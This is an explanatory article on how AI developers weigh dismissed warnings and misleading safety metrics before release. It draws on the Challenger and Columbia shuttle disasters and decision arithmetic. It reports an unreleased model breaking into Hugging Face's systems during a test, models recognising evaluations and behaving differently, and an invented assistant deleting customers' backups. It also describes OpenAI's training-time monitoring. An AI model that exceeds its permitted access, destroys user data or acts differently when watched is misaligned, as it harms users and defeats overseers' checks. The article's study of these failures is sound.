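# Dismissed Warnings and Misleading Metrics in AI Development

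## How AI developers decide that a system is safe to release

AI companies sometimes release a system after someone, often on their own staff, has warned that it may be dangerous. A dismissed warning is a report of danger that reached someone able to act but did not change the decision. The term does not imply that the person was wrong to go ahead. Companies also rely on proxy metrics, which are quantities that people measure in place of the one that matters, usually because the one that matters is hard to measure. Factories have counted cuts and sprains in place of measuring the risk of an explosion, and an AI company may count the harmful requests a model refuses in place of measuring the harm it will do in use. Overconfidence means believing a system is safer than the available evidence supports.

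Sociologists and accident investigators described these patterns in older industries, most famously after NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 against engineers' advice. In AI, they arise in a release process that OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have partly made public.

### Training and testing

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Its developers train it first on a vast body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning stage. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them against a set of reward signals, and they adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer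 is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behavior.

Training itself can be risky if the model has access to tools such as a code editor or the internet. Until August 2026, OpenAI did not monitor every such training run. It widened the monitoring after one of its unreleased models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, in which automatic detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that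 the alert was false. The company estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, an aspiration for now.

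An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In many evaluations, staff give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software scores the results. OpenAI uses one group of evaluations, on subjects like mathematics, coding and conversation, as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". A second group tests safety, and a bad result can block a launch. In May 2025, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to block launches.

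For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, testers try to find the most a model can do. They use a version that almost never refuses requests, so that training to refuse does not hide an ability. They treat the result as a lower bound because users may later find better ways to elicit the ability. Alignment means making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial auditing, and covers the shortcomings of each.

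In red teaming, employees and outside specialists deliberately try to provoke bad behavior from a model. The outsiders can report what they find, but the developer decides whether to release the model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which does such testing itself, objects that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the company is using the model internally. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own controls, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. Models can also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they may be in a test, so a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere.

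Experienced employees also spend long sessions with a new model before launch, looking for faults that the automatic tests miss. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks". The testers' judgments are hard to compare with a percentage score. The testers had no veto either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o although some of them felt that its behavior was slightly off.

Before a wide release, developers often run a final A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others get the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users may not know what the company is testing, and they may like responses that aren't good for them.

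### Review, release and after

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which risks require which safeguards before training or release can proceed. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

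Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks how its models could contribute to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework concerns harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

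At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into one report and the planned safeguards into another. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders appointed by top management for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient, but it cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

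OpenAI is now revising this framework, and even who prepares the evidence has become contentious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. In August 2026, the company judged that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the rating, the first at that level, and the need for stronger safeguards.

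Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They send the report and the colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The two bodies normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must explicitly approve it if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

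Competition can affect whether a developer would stop. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because, Anthropic argues, if a careful company paused by itself, careless ones might set the pace. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

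At both companies, executives who are also responsible for commercial success therefore make the final decision, often on evidence that is open to interpretation. Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Many ordinary updates do not go through such a review. OpenAI applies its framework to an incremental update mainly when it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A change in a chatbot's tone would normally go through the evaluations, the hands-on sessions and the A/B test. In its 2025 account of this process, OpenAI did not name an officer or committee with the final say.

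After release, evidence about a system's safety comes from automatic monitoring, employees, users' complaints, regulators and the press. OpenAI has response teams that investigate possible incidents, contain them and look for the cause, while the company checks whether the law requires it to report them. A developer can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o.

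### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has built an assistant that works unattended on a customer's computer for hours. The automatic safety evaluation consists of 2,000 short requests to delete or leak files, and the assistant refuses 1,988 of them, or 99.4%. The previous model, which could handle only short tasks, refused 97% and has been on sale for six months without a serious complaint. Two testers also give the new assistant 40 long jobs by hand. In three of them, it runs out of disk space and deletes the customer's backups to make room. The testers ask the head of product for a two-week delay. The head of product replies that the assistant has the best safety score in the company's history, and releases it on schedule.

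The testers' message is a dismissed warning because it reached the person who could delay the release, and the release went ahead. The refusal rate is a proxy metric for the chance that the assistant will destroy something a customer needs. It comes from short requests in which somebody asks for the damage, but nobody asked for it in the testers' jobs. Running 20,000 short requests would make the 99.4% figure more precise, but it still would not measure the risk in long jobs.

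The testers' figure is rough. With three failures in 40 jobs, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from under 2% to about 20%. Even the low end would mean many lost backups in a widely used product. The head of product is overconfident in treating the assistant as safe for long unattended work, because the score does not cover such work and the six months without reported problems involved a model that could not do it.

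### Unnoticed, concealed and reasonably rejected dangers

If the testers had tried only short jobs, the backups would have been in the same danger and nobody would have known. Any fault would then lie in the testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations before partly restoring it. A message that reaches only a team leader without authority over the release is a borderline case of a dismissed warning, because somebody saw the danger but nobody who could act on it was told.

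Concealment requires an intention to mislead. If the testers' manager had cut the three failures from the report, the head of product would have decided on false information. But a warning can be dismissed even when everyone has been honest and the file is complete, so the two problems need different remedies. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, offers more than one recipient for these reports, and promises protection from retaliation. Such a channel can get a warning past a manager who would suppress it, but the executive who receives it may still read it and change nothing.

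A warning that someone weighs and reasonably rejects is harder to distinguish from one that is wrongly dismissed, because outsiders see a report followed by a release in both cases. If the head of product had asked the engineers to examine the three failures, and they had found that every deleted backup had a duplicate the assistant could not reach, releasing on schedule might have been sensible. The testers' message would still count as a dismissed warning, since it did not change the decision, but dismissing it would not have been a mistake, because someone would have checked the danger it described. In the original story, the head of product responded to the testers' report about long jobs by citing a score that measured only short jobs.

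### How the patterns reinforce one another

The good score reassured the head of product and made the testers' warning look like an anecdote set against a measurement. Suppose three months then pass without a complaint, because few customers have yet left the assistant alone for a whole night and some who have lost a backup will not find out until they need it. The head of product concludes that the score was right and the testers were too anxious. At the next release, the head of product gives the same score more weight and the same two testers less, and the testers may not bother to write.

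Three months without reported problems are some evidence of safety, and testers who repeatedly raise false alarms deserve less attention. But in the example, nobody counts deleted backups after the release, so the lack of reports doesn't show whether the assistant is safe or has caused damage that nobody has noticed.

A record without incidents may also reflect how little the earlier systems could do. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. That reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that broke into Hugging Face was not monitored because the company had underestimated what it could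 do. His explanation does not establish that the uneventful releases before it caused the misjudgment.

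## Normalization of deviance: how a known fault becomes acceptable

In the invented company, a known fault came to look harmless after three quiet months. At NASA, a similar change took more than four years and ended on January 28, 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes reconstructing the decisions behind the launch from an archive of over 122,000 pages. She found a pattern she called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed.

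### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them from stacked steel segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition, pressure pushed the first, or primary, ring into the gap between the metal parts to seal it. If that ring failed, the secondary ring would take over. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

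Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure would push the metal parts together. A test in 1977 showed that the parts bent apart instead, so the secondary ring might lose contact just when the joint needed it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause serious trouble, and the two sides were still arguing in 1985 about how large it was.

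In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring was not a reliable backup and moved the joint into "Criticality 1", the category for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several of the managers involved still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

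### From anomaly to accepted risk

The first damage appeared on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring in a field joint, one of the joints that workers assembled at the launch site. Nobody raised the damage at the review before the third flight.

Thiokol's engineers then attributed the damage to jets of gas that came through small holes in the putty and burned the ring where they struck it. They calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. The difference, about 5%, became the safety margin.

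When the tenth flight, in February 1984, came back with erosion in two joints, the engineers could say what had happened and how bad it could get. In its problem report, Marshall noted that more erosion was possible and that this was "not a constraint to future launches". Nobody had expected such damage in 1981, but NASA's top review board now approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

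A safety check was making the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the two rings. At low pressure, the putty could hide a leak, so they raised the pressure, but the stronger blast made more holes in the putty. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers and managers knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it proved that the primary ring could seal.

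In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. This was a more dangerous kind of damage because the gas had attacked the primary rings before they sealed. Thiokol concluded that cold had made this damage more likely and that the next flight might show it too, yet wrote that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable."

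An April 1985 flight exceeded the calculated erosion limit of 0.090 inches, which assumed that the primary ring would seal. When engineers took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints in June, they found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the limit, and the secondary ring had begun to erode. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify holding a launch. He then waived it for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger. He reasoned that the ring had been faulty from the start, that the leak test had missed it because it used only 100 pounds per square inch, and that the stronger test would catch the next faulty ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar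 analysis for the field joints was suspect too.

In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a new design. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the Challenger launch, a clerk marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up in the final reviews.

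*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual summary of this record, that O-rings eroded on 14 of the 24 missions before the Challenger accident and on nine of the last ten. The Commission's flight-by-flight table supports those totals only if they include flights whose rings showed heat effects without measurable erosion. Twelve of the 24 flights had erosion and two had heat effects alone. Among the last ten, eight had erosion and one had heat effects alone. Only two of the first nine flights had any known damage, though the boosters from a third sank before anyone could inspect them. A booster manager said after the accident that erosion was by then "no longer considered an anomaly".

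### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. In early 1985, they had tested an O-ring at several temperatures by squeezing it between metal plates and then drawing the plates apart to imitate the opening joint. At 100°F, the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it still had not regained contact when they ended the test after ten minutes. In flight, the secondary ring had only a fraction of a second to respond.

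According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's engineers began presenting their charts by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Someone on the line objected that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the rings from both flights, replied that the cold flight had been much worse. The others asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he could not.

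George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the secondary ring would seal if the primary was slow to do so. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April.

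Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

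Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. At earlier reviews, NASA had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, but he testified that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." This reversed the burden of proof, because the launch now had to be shown unsafe to be stopped rather than shown safe to proceed. Thiokol's engineers could hardly meet this demand. They had no flight data below 53°F because no shuttle had flown in such cold, so the lack of evidence that worried them counted in favor of launching. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held even on Challenger's last flight.

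NASA's managers remembered the discussion differently. Hardy said it resembled many earlier ones, and Mulloy denied having told Thiokol to reconsider. They also had some supporting evidence. A full-size O-ring had sealed in time in two tests at 30°F, although those tests used a laboratory device rather than an actual booster joint.

Vaughan argues that the burden of proof shifted because Thiokol had changed its position. The contractor had recommended flying with the same joint many times before, so NASA's managers wanted it to justify the change. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, replies that the burden always lies with whoever proposes to risk lives. Vaughan's account makes the managers' behavior understandable, but Allinson's argument about what they should have done is stronger. Thiokol had certified the boosters on January 9, before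 anyone forecast a freezing launch, so that approval was little evidence that launching in the cold would be safe.

### The flights missing from the temperature data

The participants discussed temperature by comparing the seven flights on which field-joint rings had been damaged. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three incidents; the warmest, at 75°F, had two; and the five in between had one each. On a graph, these points form a shallow U, and damage seems to have little to do with cold.

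The comparison left out every flight without damage, all of which had taken place at 66°F or above. With those flights included, the Commission found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty warmer ones. A graph of damaged flights alone cannot show whether cold makes damage more likely, because it doesn't show what share of cold and warm flights were damaged.

Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the introduction to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, a 1989 reanalysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. They used data from the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters to fit a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how an event's probability changes with another quantity. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure for a launch at 31°F, the joint temperature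 that morning. Waiting until the joint reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. Cherry wonders whether the people at the meeting might have reached the right answer even from the incomplete graph if the 75°F flight had had one incident instead of two.

The 13% estimate is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight, and the estimate assumes that the same trend continued down to that temperature. The temperature pattern also concerns the field joints, one of which failed on Challenger. If the nozzle joints are included, ten of the warmer flights had damage as well, which helps explain why engineers who had seen all the damage did not think of cold first. Still, the reanalysis needed no data from the accident, and anyone at the teleconference could have added the missing flights to the graph.

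### How the fault became acceptable

Vaughan attributes the normalization of deviance to three causes working together. The first, which she calls the production of culture, took place among the engineers and managers who dealt with the boosters. When they found damage after a flight, they treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and flew again. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and the next safe return turned the standard into a precedent. From then on, they compared new damage with earlier damage instead of the original expectation of no damage. Mulloy told the Commission that his reviews checked whether the latest findings lay "within our experience base". Each flight with worse damage widened that base. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) describes the result as an incremental descent into poor judgment.

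This process depended on the lack of bad consequences. Feynman compared it to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer. Vaughan objects that the engineers relied on tests and calculations as well as on luck. After they made repairs, several flights sometimes passed without damage, which suggested that the repairs had worked. Her objection is convincing for the early flights but weaker after June 1985, when a ring had eroded far beyond the calculated limit and launches continued with a new explanation.

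Vaughan's "culture of production" includes production pressure, the influence of schedules, budgets and competition on safety decisions. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget, and the agency had sped up its launch schedule to keep its funding. Its engineers had trained in a profession that treats compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. A manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster it planned to reuse, whereas the O-ring erosion, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences". The project's chief engineer told her that, because a redesign cost money and time, anyone who wanted one had to show "a technical issue that is unsafe to fly", so the burden of proof was on them even before the teleconference.

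Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labor and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall listed temperature as a concern. The version that reached NASA's top review was one page long and didn't mention temperature. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, told the Commission that his office kept a log of anomalies. Erosion never entered the log because the booster project no longer classed it as an anomaly.

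The same thing happened on the night before the launch. Managers on the teleconference dismissed the engineers' warning, and the people with final authority over the launch never received it. At about 11:30 p.m., shortly after the teleconference, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings because he considered that matter resolved at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Presidential Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

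### The amoral calculator

Vaughan had started with a different theory, which scholars of corporate crime call the amoral calculator model. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the model, in which decision-makers break rules when they expect to gain more than they lose. Applied to Challenger, it implies that managers knew the launch was dangerous and traded safety for the schedule. The Commission's account of deadlines, waivers and warnings that stopped halfway up the hierarchy seemed to fit, and Vaughan chose the case as an example of misconduct.

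Thirteen months into the project, Vaughan checked three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's rulebooks and found that the rules had allowed all three. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that permitted an exception after an extra review, but commission members had understood "waiving" a launch constraint as ignoring it. Vaughan also found that the words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman in the booster charts, appeared in the charts for other parts of the shuttle. According to a NASA document from before the first flight, some risk would always remain in such an experimental vehicle, and engineers had to state whether they accepted it.

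The archive also showed that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the earlier analyses that found the erosion acceptable. This contradicts the picture of engineers who had warned for years while managers ignored them. Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the Commission that laboratory tests of the secondary ring's first moments had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol is also hard to reconcile with the picture of a manager determined to launch whatever the risk.

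Some of Vaughan's reinterpretations are less persuasive. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a field-joint failure would be a catastrophe. Vaughan notes that "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, so people at NASA would not have read it as a special alarm. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which was not official terminology. The Presidential Commission also found that Marshall broke a rule by not reporting the launch constraint to Aldrich's level, and it concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The archive provides strong evidence against the "amoral calculator" explanation for the years in which the erosion became routine, but the evidence is less clear for the final half hour at Thiokol, when four managers overrode engineers who were telling them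 to stop.

### Columbia

In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle to a fault it had known about for years. During Columbia's launch, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and punctured the left wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on reentry, killing its crew of seven. According to Sedlar and colleagues, foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA first classed foam loss as an in-flight anomaly but, because it happened so often, downgraded it to an "action item" months before the accident.

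A few days after the accident, the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said. Vaughan remarks that someone in his position might have said the same about O-ring erosion before 1986.

Columbia is a useful test of Vaughan's theory because NASA knew the Challenger story and had new people in charge. If reckless individuals had caused the Challenger accident, replacing them should have helped. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts a NASA luncheon after the investigation at which a woman told Vaughan, in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

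However, the investigators' conclusions do not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. In *NASA Revisited*, she says that she testified to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. NASA's downgrading of the foam problem is better evidence, because it happened before the accident and was not influenced by her theory.

### Objections to the theory

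Allinson mainly objects that Vaughan spreads the blame until no one is responsible. She calls the launch a mistake, which to him suggests a harmless slip. She also writes that the participants, given their cultures, were unlikely to have decided otherwise. Allinson answers that managers are not cogs in a machine, and that they should have broken the rules if following them meant keeping a serious dispute from the people in charge. He adds that nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings, and that Vaughan's own book shows top officials deliberately weakening NASA's safety system.

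Vaughan does assign responsibility, much of it to what she calls "powerful elites", who shaped the design and the budget far from the engineers' daily work. Blaming only the middle managers would have left the conditions they created in place. Sedlar and colleagues likewise favor looking for weaknesses in the whole system over searching for individual errors.

Even so, the testimony does not show that the outcome was nearly inevitable. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, early that evening to alert Aldrich. Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the concern. That is easy to say after a disaster, but Lovingood gave his advice before it. NASA's culture may explain why Reinartz saw no need to call Aldrich, but he could still have called.

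Another objection is that the standard people deviated from may become visible only afterward. Vaughan largely agrees about the managers' behavior. Outsiders called it deviant after the accident, but insiders believed they were following the rules. She therefore used documents written at the time to try to reconstruct what each decision had meant to the people who made it.

A firmer answer to the objection is that the standards for the hardware were written down before the accident. The joint's designers expected no erosion, NASA required a working backup, and the engineers set a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches. The boosters failed to meet each standard in turn. NASA also classified foam loss as an anomaly before treating it as an action item. If no one has recorded in advance what counts as abnormal, an investigator cannot make this comparison and may mistake an ordinary accepted risk for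 deviance because it ended badly. NASA described flaws in many other shuttle parts as acceptable, and most of them never caused an accident.

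## When dismissing a warning is a mistake

Whether dismissing a warning was a mistake depends on how likely and how serious the danger looked at the time, and how easily someone could have learned more. Even if an accident shows that the warning was correct, the person who dismissed it may have judged reasonably, and someone who overruled an objection before a safe flight may have judged badly.

### What can happen to a warning

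In the invented company, two testers saw an assistant delete customers' backups and wrote to the head of product, who overruled them. Their warning could have failed in other ways. They might have said nothing because the schedule was tight. They might have told a team leader who kept it to himself, or who passed it on as a "disk-space error" that the head of product took for a minor storage bug. Or the head of product might have ordered a partial fix, such as a ban on deleting any folder named "backup", which would not have protected backups with other names.

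The warning counts as dismissed only if it reaches the head of product, who then misreads it, overrules it or orders a fix that leaves the danger in place. Such a fix can be the hardest of these mistakes to notice afterwards because a response is on file. NASA's stronger leak test, which made more holes in the putty, was one such fix.

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared public inquiries into three major disasters to study how organizations overlook or misread danger for long periods. He found that institutions had held rigid beliefs, been distracted from the real danger by "decoy" problems, and ignored complaints from outsiders. In the invented company, the refusal rate could become a decoy if the staff spent their weeks raising it from 99.4% to 99.6% while the assistant kept deleting backups in long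 jobs.

Turner called such cases failures of foresight. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he called the time before a disaster, when warning signs build up unrecognized, the "incubation period". *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian lecture slides on the book, gives his definition of a disaster, which includes the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. By this definition, people can follow every accepted precaution and still be heading for a disaster. According to the slides, knowledge of risks is also unevenly distributed, so a disaster may surprise the managers but not the people who had complained. However, Turner started with disasters and looked back for their causes, and organizations that had similar unrecognized signs but no accident rarely get a public inquiry.

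A warning may also reach the right people and fail to stand out. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) examined Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941. American intelligence could read Japanese codes, and Washington had predicted many of Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the information that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of conflicting or mistaken information around them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, the signals included decoded cables and ship movements, but she found as much noise as signal.

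Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy Department sent a message that began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning" (reprinted in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*). The message predicted a landing in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo, and did not mention Hawaii. An officer in Hawaii could take the warning seriously and still expect the attack thousands of miles away.

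The economist Thomas Schelling observed in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people tend not to act until they are certain the moment has come, and that by then they have usually missed it (reproduced in *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) likewise argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War that military planners should not count on getting an unambiguous warning. If they are right, people sometimes have to act on warnings that will probably turn out to be wrong.

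### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

Suppose that 1% of a company's releases have a serious hidden flaw, and that its reviewers object to 80% of the flawed releases and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 releases, 100 are flawed, and the reviewers object to 80 of them. They also object to 1,980 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 2,060 objections, or 3.9%, are to flawed releases. In general, if *p* is the share of releases with a flaw, *h* the share of flawed releases that draw an objection and *f* the share of sound ones that do, the chance that a release is flawed, given an objection, is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

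These reviewers are useful because an objection from them raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to 3.9%, and their silence lowers it to about 0.25%. But if an executive overrules every objection, about 96% of those releases will still turn out to be sound, and the executive may conclude that the reviewers worry too much.

If stopping the release lets the company find and remove any flaw, stopping costs only the delay. Going ahead costs nothing if the release is sound and causes the full harm if it is flawed. With a 3.9% chance of a flaw, stopping is right if the harm would be more than about 26 times as costly as the delay. If the delay costs $1 million and the flaw would do $10 million of damage, going ahead has an expected cost of about $390,000, so overruling the reviewers is right even if this release turns out to be flawed. If the flaw would do $100 million of damage, the expected cost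 is $3.9 million, so overruling them is a mistake even though the release will probably go well.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. In every row of this table, the reviewers object to 80% of flawed releases.

| Releases with a serious flaw | Sound releases that draw an objection | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Stopping is right if the harm exceeds the cost of delay by a factor of |
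|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 3.9% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.4% | 251 |
| 5% | 20% | 17% | 6 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 7 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.6% | 63 |

The base rate, meaning the share of releases that are flawed, is hard to know for a new kind of system. An executive might take a rate of 0.1% from a long line of simple products and apply it to an assistant that works alone all night, when the true rate might be closer to 5%. The factor would then be 251 when it should be 6.

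False alarms matter more here than missed flaws. Catching every flawed release would lower the factor only from 26 to 21, while objecting to 5% of sound releases instead of 20% would lower it to 7. But if a company discourages false alarms too strongly, reviewers who fear being wrong may also keep quiet about real flaws.

Each objection in the table has less than a one-in-five chance of being right, so an executive who demands proof of a flaw would overrule all of them. An executive who counts only the company's own losses will also delay too rarely, because the company pays for a delay while customers or strangers may suffer most of the harm from a flaw.

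Stopping and going ahead are rarely the only choices. Suppose a delay costs $1 million and a flaw would do $20 million of damage. After an objection, going ahead has an expected cost of about $780,000, slightly less than stopping. Now suppose engineers can run a $50,000 check that detects 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound releases. If the company runs the check and stops only when it flags a problem, the expected total cost is about $260,000, including damage from missed flaws. With the other figures unchanged, checking is cheaper than both alternatives for any harm between about $5 million and $210 million. Below that range, going ahead without the check is cheaper. Above it, stopping at once is cheaper because a missed flaw would do so much damage.

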